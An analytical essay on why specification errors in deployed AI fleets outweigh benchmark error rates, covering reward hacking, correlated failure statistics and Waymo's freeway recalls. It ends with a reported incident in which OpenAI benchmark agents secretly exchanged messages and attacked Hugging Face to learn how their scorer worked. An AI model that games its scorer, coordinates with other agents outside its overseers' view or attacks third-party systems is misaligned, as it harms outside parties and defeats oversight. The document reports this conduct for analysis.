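# Why one deployed specification error costs more than a benchmark error: scale, irreversibility and correlated failure

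## What a specification error is and how a benchmark counts errors

A specification error in an AI system is a difference between the objective or priorities its designers gave it, or trained it on, and what they wanted. Developers usually measure how often a system goes wrong with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items on which they run the system and count its wrong answers. Once the system is deployed, its operator runs many copies of the same software at once, sends updates to all of them, and lets them take actions that people sometimes cannot reverse. One mistake in the objective can then appear in every copy and do harm far out of proportion to the error rate on the benchmark.

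### Specification errors, slips and missing ability

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot and rewards it for speed. The clock for each job stops when the parcel leaves the robot's gripper, and the software records the parcel as "delivered" at that moment. The company wanted parcels to reach people, but the objective it wrote down was for parcels to leave the robot quickly. Dropping a parcel quickly meets both goals at a house with a covered porch, but when the house is behind a locked gate, the robot meets only the written objective by putting the parcel on the pavement and driving off.

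Suppose instead that low sun briefly blinds the camera and the robot leaves a parcel at number 16 rather than number 18. This is a random slip. The objective doesn't reward it, and the robot would probably deliver the next parcel on that street correctly. Or suppose the customer lives up a flight of stairs and the robot has wheels. The robot then lacks an ability, which no change to its reward will fix.

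*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification formally. Let r\*(x, y) be how good output y is in situation x by the designers' own standard, and r̃(x, y) the proxy reward used in training. Misspecification occurs whenever r̃ fails to preserve the order in which r\* ranks the outputs. At the locked gate, r\* ranks "ring, wait three minutes, hand over the parcel" above "drop it on the pavement after twenty seconds", and r̃ reverses that order. A reward that gave every delivery double the points it deserved would not be misspecified, because the order would stay the same. Misspecification does not always do damage, and the paper, following an earlier formal treatment, reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimising the proxy lowers performance under r\*. A robot that never discovered how much time it could save by dropping parcels on the pavement would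 have the same faulty objective but do little harm.

The gap can occur in several places. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from training environments with loopholes, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The robot's clock is a flawed reward. A loophole in the environment would be a depot system that marks a parcel as delivered whenever the robot scans its barcode twice. The gap can also arise outside training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) concentrates on flaws in the task that a model receives during deployment. For example, a dispatcher who types "empty the van by noon" could cause the robot to leave parcels on the pavement, even if nobody changed the reward.

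Watching an agent's behaviour is often not enough to tell a specification error from a lack of skill. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, learners edit the reward of a simple agent that can end its run in a pit. With 5 points for the pit, the agent went for it because it had not learned well enough; avoiding the pit was still the better policy. Above a threshold of 7.774 points, the pit becomes the best policy, and with 20 points the agent found it in 10 out of 10 training runs. The two agents looked alike, and *Q-Learning Lab* acknowledges that the 5-point case was at first mistaken for reward hacking. The cases could be told apart because in a toy world one can compute the best policy and compare it with the agent's. The difference matters for repair because more training should fix the 5-point agent but would only make the 20-point agent go for the pit more reliably.

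### Why the error comes back

Engineers called this kind of failure "systematic" long before language models. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor can eliminate. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, lists errors in a system's specification among the causes and contrasts them with hardware failures from wear and tear. Restarting the robot or swapping it for another from the same line does not help.

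The locked gate is the trigger, and the error recurs whenever the trigger does, so its frequency depends on the surroundings as much as on the robot. The company might not see the error for a year in a suburb of open porches, but would see it every morning in a district of gated courtyards. According to a note in the IEC's safety standard 61508, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can put a reasonably accurate rate on random hardware failures but not on systematic ones, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

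"Deterministic" is too strong a word for a language model, which draws its output partly at random. The trigger then makes the wrong action likely rather than certain. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, handle this by asking a model the same question many times and splitting its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around the typical one. Bias can be divided into how far the behaviour departs from the training objective and how far that objective departs from the intended one, which is the specification error. In one experiment, 320 answers to each question of a science test were drawn from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while the bias stayed the same, so averaging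 reduces random slips but not systematic errors.

Their main result is that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, which accounted for much of the error on hard tasks. This is awkward for the view that specification errors are the chief worry. But they believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification of the reward, so the experiment gives little idea of how much error comes from misspecification when the objective is wrong. They worry that such error would come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. The models they tested also date from 2025. It seems fair to conclude that slips make up a good part of current failures, and that greater capability alone will not remove specification errors.

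### Four working assumptions behind a score

To score the robot, the company sends it to 500 test addresses, records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and takes the mean. Ten failures give 98% accuracy, or an error rate of 2%. Suppose that a person checks each delivery, since a test whose clock stopped at the same moment as the reward's would count a parcel on the pavement as a success. To treat 2% as the robot's error rate, the company must still assume that the test deliveries are independent, the world resets after each one, every error counts equally, and no error harms anyone.

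Errors are independent if, given the overall error rate, a failure in one case doesn't change the probability of failure in the next. Evaluators sometimes state a version of this assumption explicitly. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) assumes that repeated runs of a model on one input are independent, with no carry-over through caches or services that retain information from earlier calls.

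Resetting the environment takes work. Software agents create files, install packages and edit code as they go, and *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a measurement system for agents, warns that without an explicit reset later tasks may inherit hidden state, so that results depend on the order of the tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to wipe and re-seed the environment for every trial. As far as anyone can check, evaluators mostly do reset it. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed the documentation of agent benchmarks and found evidence of a reset for τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For some others, the documentation doesn't make clear exactly what evaluators restore between attempts. In the robot example, a reset means that someone picks the parcel up off the pavement and puts it back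 in the van. Resets also make it possible to average over many attempts. Hägele and colleagues point out that such averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because usually nobody can restore the earlier state.

A mean score gives every error equal weight. In a 500-task benchmark, leaving a birthday card at the wrong house lowers the score as much as leaving a box of insulin in the rain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that accuracy does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from an agent deleting files. It weights violations of a task's rules by severity (0.25, 0.5 or 1) and keeps the resulting safety score out of its overall reliability score, since an average would hide rare and severe failures.

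Evaluators set up benchmarks so that errors harm no one. When an agent's task is to send an email, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* has evaluators inspect the logs of a mock mail server, so no real person receives anything. As long as the sandbox contains the agent's actions, a mistake only lowers its score. Outside the sandbox, a mistake can destroy someone's data. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

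### How precise the score is

Of the four assumptions, independence has received the most statistical attention, because the error bar on a score depends on it. The result on a single item is 1 or 0, and if p is the probability of an error, its variance is p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the mean of n items has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate one would find with an unlimited supply of similar items:

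SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 items and a 2% error rate, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), about 0.0063, or 0.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from roughly 0.8% to 3.2%. For rates this close to zero, *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework Inspect, recommends the Wilson interval, which here gives about 1.1% to 3.6%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

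Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed that real test items often break the independence assumption. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to miss several of them. Miller's correction starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same group, or cluster: the product of the two scores' distances from the mean, divided by n². If items in a cluster fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case each cluster counts as a single observation. He computed both versions for Anthropic models on three well-known tests:

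| Test | What ties the items together | Plain standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that the DROP items gave about as much information as one ninth as many independent items would. If the robot's 500 addresses come from 50 streets of ten houses each, and the robot either succeeds at every house on a street or fails at every one, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, as large as the error rate itself. The ten failures may all come from one street with locked gates, in which case the company has counted one specification error ten times.

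Evaluators have had these formulas for years but use them unevenly. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that the dominant practice is still to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. He re-examined a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. (He had only the totals, and says that item-by-item data could only lower that count.) Chandrahas is presenting a tool to fix the problem, so he has some reason to stress it, but Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, also say that accuracy is typically reported without any measure of uncertainty. Inspect has better defaults. Its scorers typically report accuracy with a plain standard error, though the evaluator has to switch on clustering. In the United States,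 NIST released a draft of recommended practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment in early 2026, noting that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Items and copies

Clustering corrections fix the error bar on a score when test items are not independent, meaning that one question carries information about another. In deployment, the independence of copies matters instead, and copies are not independent if the failure of one makes it more likely that others are failing too. Even a perfectly drawn set of test items does not measure this.

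Suppose the company draws its 500 addresses at random from the whole city, so the 2% is as reliable as a sample of that size allows, and then deploys 1,000 copies. As long as locked gates turn up here and there, a few copies fail each day and customer service copes. Then a large landlord locks all its courtyards one Monday, and that morning every copy with a parcel for one of them leaves it on the pavement. The copies had the same faulty objective all along, but now many of them encounter locked gates at once. The long-run average failure rate might still be 2%, but the correlation between copies makes the bad days much worse.

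In real test results, different patterns of failure can produce the same average. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and varied more between questions, on word problems about simple tables than on problems about whether an argument is logically valid. Higher consistency is not always better. The measure that Rabanser and colleagues use takes the success rate on each task, doubles it, subtracts one, squares the result and averages over tasks. A robot that fails at the same ten addresses on every run gets a perfect 1 for consistency, while one that fails 2% of the time at every address gets about 0.92. The robot with the specification error therefore scores higher, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that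 an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals that its users never intended.

Two systems can have the same average error even if one fails occasionally and the other fails in many places at once. People can correct some of those failures afterwards, as evaluators do after every benchmark item, but not others. The harm from errors in a deployed system therefore depends on when the failures happen and whether anyone can undo them, which the average doesn't measure.

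## The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the delivery company now runs 4,000 robots and counts a robot as having failed on any day when someone has to go out and correct its work. Each robot has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, so the company should expect an average of four failures a day, whether the robots fail independently or all at once. However, the daily number of failures varies more around that average if the robots fail together.

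### The variance of the number of failures

Let N be the number of copies, p the chance that each one fails on a given day, and K the number that fail that day. Each copy has a variable X that equals 1 if the copy fails and 0 if it doesn't, so K is the sum of the X's. The variance of each X is p(1 − p), as it was for a single benchmark item. If the copies are independent, the variance of K is the sum of these variances, Np(1 − p).

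If they aren't independent, the variance of the sum also includes a covariance for every ordered pair of different copies. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by p(1 − p), so each pair contributes ρp(1 − p). There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, which gives

Var(K) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the robots, Np(1 − p) is 3.996. The mean is 4 in every row below.

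| Correlation ρ | Value of the square bracket | Standard deviation of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 40.99 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 126.4 |

A correlation of 0.01 matters little between two robots but a lot in a fleet of 4,000. If one robot fails, the chance that any other particular robot fails on the same day rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so the expected number of other failures rises from 4 to 44. Weak correlations matter more in large fleets because the number of pairs grows with the square of the fleet size. With 4,000 copies, a correlation of just 0.00025 is enough to double the variance of the daily failure count, and it would be too small to detect by watching two robots.

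The derivation assumes that every pair of robots has the same ρ. In practice, robots in one district will have more in common than robots in different cities, but the formula still holds if every robot has the same p and ρ is the average over all pairs.

The measured correlation also depends on the period over which failures are counted. *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, gives the example of gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may come a long time apart. Someone could therefore find little correlation when counting failures by the day and a good deal more when counting by the year.

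### How many independent copies the fleet is worth

Dividing N by the square bracket gives the effective number of independent copies:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective size of a fleet is the number of independent robots whose failed fraction would vary as much from day to day as the real fleet's does. If the correlation ρ between any two robots' failures is 0.01, the 4,000 robots have an effective size of about 98. Buying another 4,000 raises it to 99, and no number of additional robots can raise it above 1/ρ, which is 100. At ρ = 1, the whole fleet has an effective size of one.

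The same arithmetic applies to test scores. For the test addresses that came in streets of ten, the term in brackets was 1 + 9 × 1 = 10, so the standard error grew by a factor of √10.

The number of failures usually becomes more predictable as a fleet grows. If failures are independent, their standard deviation is half the mean in a fleet of 4,000 robots and a twentieth of the mean in a fleet of 400,000. If failures are correlated at ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation stays at a little over three times the mean however large the fleet becomes. The effective number of 98 for the 4,000 robots matches only the variance, and far more than 98 can fail on a bad day.

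### The beta factor

Reliability engineers came to this problem through redundancy. When they install two pumps where one would do, they want to know how often both will fail at once. Rausand attributes such failures to a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. His list of typical coupling factors includes shared location, maintenance staff and software.

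The simplest way to put a number on coupling is the beta-factor model. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit it to Fleming and describe it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model for the same reason. Engineers split the failure rate λ of each component into failures it suffers alone and common-cause events that take down its whole group:

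λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf

β = λ_ccf / λ

Two pumps each have a 0.001 chance of being out of action when needed. If they fail independently, both are out one time in a million. With β = 0.05, a common cause disables both about 50 times in a million, while independent failures add only about one more. A third pump would cut the chance of all the pumps failing independently to roughly one in a billion, but the common cause would still disable all three about 50 times in a million. When failures are rare, β in this model is almost equal to ρ.

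A single β treats every member of a group alike. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant in which a component can belong to several groups, each with its own β, and the βs add up. A robot might have a β of 0.03 for the software that all 4,000 robots share and 0.02 for a depot computer that it shares with 200 others. The remaining 95% of its failures would be independent of other robots' failures.

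### Estimating the common part

Where records exist, engineers can estimate how often components fail together from counts of past failures. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures at nuclear power plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how analysts use it. For a group of redundant components, they count the failure events that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on, and divide each count by the total. These ratios, known as alpha factors, distinguish losing two pumps out of four from losing all four, which a single β can't do. Because the counts are small, analysts start from a prior estimate based on a wider set of equipment and update it with data for the component in question.

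How often pumps fail together depends a good deal on the cause. In one class of motor-driven pump failures, about 1.1% of events involve exactly two pumps. Among events with an environmental cause, such as heat or flooding, the share is 3.5%.

The number of common-cause events in the database has also fallen, from 32.8 a year for 1997–2001 to only 3.3 a year for 2017–2020, and the events in which a whole group failed fell from 5 a year to one every two years. This is good news about the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make estimation increasingly difficult. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) had already pointed out that analysts generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total but very little about how often it fails along with others.

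Software engineers usually have even less evidence, so some of them score a system's defences. One scheme that Shorthill and colleagues discuss grades 19 defences from 0 (strong) to 1 (absent) and multiplies the grades to get β. They object that one good grade can outweigh many bad ones. If 18 defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, β is 0.083, even though nearly every defence is missing.

Shorthill and colleagues prefer to estimate β by adding points. An analyst grades eight features of the system, including diversity, separation, testing and safety culture, from A (poor) to E (ideal). Each grade carries points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. For hardware, β is 0.3 if every grade is A and 0.001 if every grade is E. The scheme's inventor chose these limits to match values reported in the literature. For software, Shorthill and colleagues raise the upper limit to 0.999 and give more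 weight to diversity and human interaction, because redundant components that run identical software share its defects.

The 0.999 is a judgement about what could happen, made without failure data to check it. Lagos and Ávila put generic β values for well-designed redundant equipment at about 1% to 10%, with larger values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. Copies of one AI system share at least their design and maintenance, so values from this hardware range are probably too low for them, but a new fleet has no event records from which to estimate by how much.

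### Correlation alone leaves the expected cost unchanged

Suppose every failure costs the company $500. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and this holds whether or not the parts are independent. So for a cost of c per failure,

E[cK] = c(E[X₁] + … + E[X_N]) = cNp

The company pays $2,000 a day on average, whatever the value of ρ. If the robots fail independently, most days cost somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000. If they all fail together, one day in a thousand costs $2 million and the rest cost nothing.

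Multiplying the error rate by the number of copies and the cost per failure gives the right expected cost, even if the copies all fail at once, provided the rate is right for the conditions in which the copies work. This leaves a gap in the argument that a deployed specification error costs more because many copies make it at once.

Correlation can save money. Suppose the only cost is a $10,000 investigation on any day with at least one failure, however many robots fail. A fleet whose robots fail independently has a failure on 98% of days and costs about $9,800 a day. A fleet whose robots all fail together needs an investigation one day in a thousand, which costs $10 a day on average. The objection that engineers can repair a shared error once for every copy depends on costs like this, which don't rise with the number of robots that fail.

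For correlation to raise the expected cost, each further failure has to cost more than the ones before it, at least beyond some point. A cost function f(K) is convex if the cost of one more failure never falls as K grows. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints, so for any K between 0 and N,

f(K) ≤ (1 − K/N) f(0) + (K/N) f(N)

Since the mean of K is Np, taking expectations on both sides gives

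E[f(K)] ≤ (1 − p) f(0) + p f(N)

The right-hand side is the expected cost when either all copies fail together or none do. If the cost is convex, no other pattern of failures with the same p has a higher expected cost. If the cost is concave, as with the single investigation, the inequality reverses and this pattern has the lowest expected cost.

### When failures beyond a capacity cost extra

Suppose the company's staff can attend to 20 robots a day, and each failure beyond the twentieth costs an extra $5,000 because the parcel spoils or someone steals it before staff arrive. The expected extra cost is $5,000 times the expected number of failures beyond 20, E[max(K − 20, 0)].

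The staff can handle up to 20 failures a day. If the robots fail independently, failures would exceed that limit about once in 1.4 million years, and the expected excess is around two billionths of a failure a day. If the robots all fail together, failures exceed the limit by 3,980 on one day in a thousand, so the expected excess is 3.98 a day, which is almost every failure in the fleet.

At ρ = 0.01 the answer also depends on what causes the correlation, which ρ doesn't measure. In one possible fleet, the weather or the addresses are worse for every robot on some days and better than average on most days. The table models this case, using a beta distribution for the shared daily risk. In another possible fleet, the robots fail independently except for a shock that disables all 4,000 about once in 100,000 days, or 270 years. Both fleets have p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01.

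| Pattern of failures | ρ | Days with no failure | Days with more than 20 | Expected excess per day | Expected total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.8% | Almost none | Almost 0 | $2,000 |
| Rare shock to all | 0.01 | 1.9% | 0.001% | 0.04 | $2,200 |
| Varying conditions | 0.01 | 69% | 5.8% | 1.5 | $9,400 |
| All together | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.98 | $21,900 |

Varying conditions overload the staff on days that add up to about three weeks a year, and the expected excess is nearly forty times that of the rare shock. The shock pattern would need a ρ of about 0.37 to produce the same excess. So even a company that knew its failure rate and correlation exactly would also need to know how many copies tend to fail at once to work out its expected cost.

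Lagos and Ávila find the same thing in standard engineering models. They set six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise β, the share of one component's failures caused by events that also make a given other component fail. They then compared the average number of components that fail in the first failure event of a 30-component system. At β = 5%, the models ranged from 1.05 to 1.91 components, and at β = 50%, from 1.94 to 15. The differences between the models also widened as the number of components grew.

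Applying a figure from a small group to a large one is therefore risky. Ma and colleagues report a related worry in the nuclear industry, where analysts derive the NRC's ratios from events within single reactor units. Some believe that applying these ratios across units would overstate the risk, because equipment in different units is probably less strongly coupled. Distance offers less protection for software that an operator updates everywhere at once.

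The capacity of 20 is invented, and whether real costs also rise faster than the number of failures is an empirical question. Later sections examine three possible causes: irreversible loss, overloaded recovery and late detection. An irreversible loss may put an operator out of business before the good days can make up for the bad one. The table illustrates overloaded recovery with an assumed limit, but in practice the limit depends on staff. Late detection lets failures accumulate for days, so failures among copies with the same fault can exceed the limit even if only a few copies fail each day.

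### Who can ignore correlation

A risk-neutral operator, which cares only about its average cost, can ignore correlation under two fairly strict conditions. Each failure must cost about the same even on the fleet's worst possible day, and the operator must be able to pay for that day and stay in business. If both hold, it should choose the system with the lowest p, regardless of ρ. A company that refunds customers when its robots deliver a newspaper late is probably in this position.

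An operator still has to know the failure rate p, and correlation makes it harder to estimate. In one year, 4,000 independent robots produce about 1,460 failures, enough to estimate p to within a few per cent. A fleet whose robots all fail together has a 69% chance of having no failures that year. Its operator could easily conclude that the robots never fail, and so misjudge both the expected cost and the spread of possible costs.

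The operator does not always pay the full cost of the worst day. Suppose the company has assets of $500,000 and goes bankrupt if it owes more. At $500 a failure, the independent fleet still costs it an average of $2,000 a day, because it can always pay. If all the robots fail together, the bill is $2 million, of which the company pays $500,000 and customers and other creditors bear the rest. With one such day in a thousand, the company pays an average of $500 a day and everyone else pays $1,500. Because bankruptcy caps what the company pays, its cost is concave in the number of failures, and it gains from correlation at other people's expense. A regulator therefore has a reason to look at ρ even where total harm is strictly proportional to the number of failures.

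An insurer that takes over the whole liability would pay an average of $2,000 a day in claims for either fleet, so the premium before any charge for risk is the same. But the insurer must have enough money on hand to pay each day's claims. For the independent fleet, $6,000 would be enough on all but about one day in ten years. The fleet that fails together produces a $2 million claim every thousand days on average, so the insurer must hold more than three hundred times as much. Holding capital costs money, so insuring that fleet should cost more. Insuring more operators spreads the risk only if they don't fail on the same day.

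Nuclear regulators already treat the two kinds of risk separately. According to Ma and colleagues, the requirements for redundant and diverse digital control systems aim mainly at cases where one digital failure disables several components or functions. A plant therefore has to show the regulator both that its controller seldom fails and what else stops working when it does.

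## How identical copies make the same error together

A correlation of 0.01 reduced the effective size of a fleet of 4,000 robots to about 98. Whether a real fleet's correlation is that high depends partly on its software and partly on what the copies encounter as they work.

### Same software, same trigger, same action

On the Monday when the landlord locked all its courtyards, the robots made the same error because they shared a faulty objective and met the same trigger that morning. No robot broke down, and none influenced another.

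Let q be the chance that a robot meets the trigger on a given day, and s the chance that it then takes the wrong action. Its chance of failing through this error is p = qs. Let r be the correlation between two robots' encounters with the trigger, so that both meet it with probability q² + rq(1 − q). If each then errs independently with probability s, both fail with probability s² times that. Subtracting p² leaves a covariance of s²rq(1 − q), and dividing by p(1 − p) gives

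ρ = rs(1 − q)/(1 − qs)

For a rare trigger, ρ is very nearly rs. The software determines s, which is the same for every copy, and the surroundings determine r. Identical copies therefore fail together only if they also meet the trigger together. If locked gates turn up at random around the city, r is zero and so is ρ, even though every robot has the same fault.

That conclusion assumes that the operator knows s, which it seldom does before a release. Suppose a new version has one chance in ten of containing an error that makes each robot fail on 1% of days, and otherwise has no error. The average failure rate is again 0.001. But either every copy has the error or none does, so the company will see either about 40 failures a day or none. Because the company doesn't know which, ρ is about 0.009 from its point of view, even if the triggers are scattered at random.

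Identical copies are less likely to make the same error together when their inputs or instructions differ. A robot that arrives just as a resident opens the gate never encounters the situation that triggers the error. A customer who writes "leave nothing outside" may override the faulty priority for one parcel, and businesses that use the same language model often give it quite different instructions. But the trained model is still the same, so an error that persists despite these differences can appear at every business.

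Random sampling can make two copies of a language model act differently on the same input, but it only partly protects against shared errors. Suppose 1,000 agents meet a trigger on the same day and each errs with probability 0.3. About 700 will avoid the error, but the operator can still expect roughly 300 failures, give or take 30. If every agent meets the trigger ten times, about 97% of them will err at least once.

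Triggers tied to a place, a date or an event raise r. School buses, for example, run at the same hours, and robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo passed them too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A power cut affects a whole district at once. Waymo cars shut down during one in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

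### Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes

Roadworks can trigger the same error repeatedly in one place. When a crew closes a freeway lane, every car that comes along meets the same cones until the crew removes them. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, CBS News reported in *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. By April 2026, its cars were driving into construction zones.

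Waymo described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In one event in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

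Twelve of these thirteen events fell on two days. If thirteen events were scattered at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more on any particular day would be less than one in ten million. This calculation overstates the clustering somewhat, because Waymo also refers to "other events" that it doesn't list, and its safety committee had good reason to single out the worst days. Even so, it is hard to believe that the seven Bay Area cars went wrong independently.

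The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo put the "estimated percentage with defect" at 100%. The defect was in the software, so Waymo counted every car that ran it, including the great majority that had never entered a construction zone. A carmaker recalling vehicles for a badly welded bracket might put this figure at 3%, because most of the welds are sound. Waymo's thirteen listed events work out to one for every 298 vehicles recalled.

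The filing can't be used to estimate s, the chance that a car drives into a closure when it meets one, because it lists only the cars that went in and not those that stayed out. The 100% is therefore not an estimate of s. The seven Bay Area cars may have been every Waymo car that passed those cones that day, or seven out of seventy. It is also unclear from the filing whether all seven met the same closure.

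Clustering may have helped Waymo notice the problem. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April, nine days after the first one but only one day after the group of five, and met again the day after the seven entries in May. Five events in a day are harder to put down to bad luck than a single one, and they suggest a shared cause. Correlated failures can therefore be detected sooner, which is an advantage when each one does little harm.

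### How much of it was a specification error

In its recall filing, Waymo said the defect arose because the software put too high a priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Only the first cause is a specification error, in which the car detects the cones but its software ranks the danger of staying among other traffic above the danger of entering a work zone. A car that doesn't recognise the zone would need better perception even if its priorities were perfect.

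For Phoenix, Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, which suggests a perception error. It used the "and/or" wording for the Bay Area. By Waymo's account, wrong priorities could therefore explain at most seven of the thirteen listed events.

The remedy suggests that the software's priorities played some part. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, to give them more weight against other freeway hazards, and to slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. Giving the zones more weight would have been pointless if the only problem was that the cars failed to detect them. But an engineer who finds two possible causes will sensibly fix both, so the remedy doesn't show how much each contributed.

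A passenger's account doesn't settle the question either. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up. It might have sped up because it misclassified the zone as open road or because it was moving away from another hazard.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads is a clearer example because the software detected the danger but responded wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company said its car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane it might not be able to cross.

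Whether the error is a blind spot or a faulty ranking hardly affects the correlation between copies, because every car has the same perception software and the same priorities. The freeway case is strong evidence that identical copies fail together, but much weaker evidence about specification errors in particular.

### The entries in the autumn

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the new software, but the entries continued. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, drawing on a second recall filing, 26E086, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

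Infobae (2026) reports that those last three came three days after Waymo limited where its cars could operate, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Such limits lower q, the chance that a car meets the trigger, but not s, so a car that does encounter a closure is just as likely to drive into it as before.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol units holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV said Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

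Accounts of the Burlingame incident differ. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a DMV spokesman dates it to 5 November, which would make it separate from the three entries of 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three cars entered on separate occasions. If that is right, Burlingame is clearer evidence of a recurring error than of a simultaneous one.

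Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. By then the company had stopped freeway driving throughout the United States and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

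All of this would barely affect an average. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, and an entry that ends without a crash adds nothing to that rate. Yet after eleven such entries, Waymo lost freeway service in every city where it had offered it.

If three cars running the same software drive into roadworks, that is evidence about all 4,488 cars running it, whereas the same mistake by three human taxi drivers would be little evidence about the company's other drivers. It is therefore reasonable for a regulator to act on all the cars without waiting for each one to make the mistake.

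### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Software agents can also fail together by communicating, which Waymo's cars apparently did not do. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

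These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three, from the research non-profits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to one internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. The incident broke two of the assumptions behind a benchmark score, that attempts are independent and that errors harm no one outside the test.

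OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit a particular weakness in each target program, and its instructions ruled out other approaches. The agents tried to get a passing score by any route they could find. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. This looks like a specification error that arose in training, because the instructions were clear and the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. But Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so this diagnosis rests on what the agents did.

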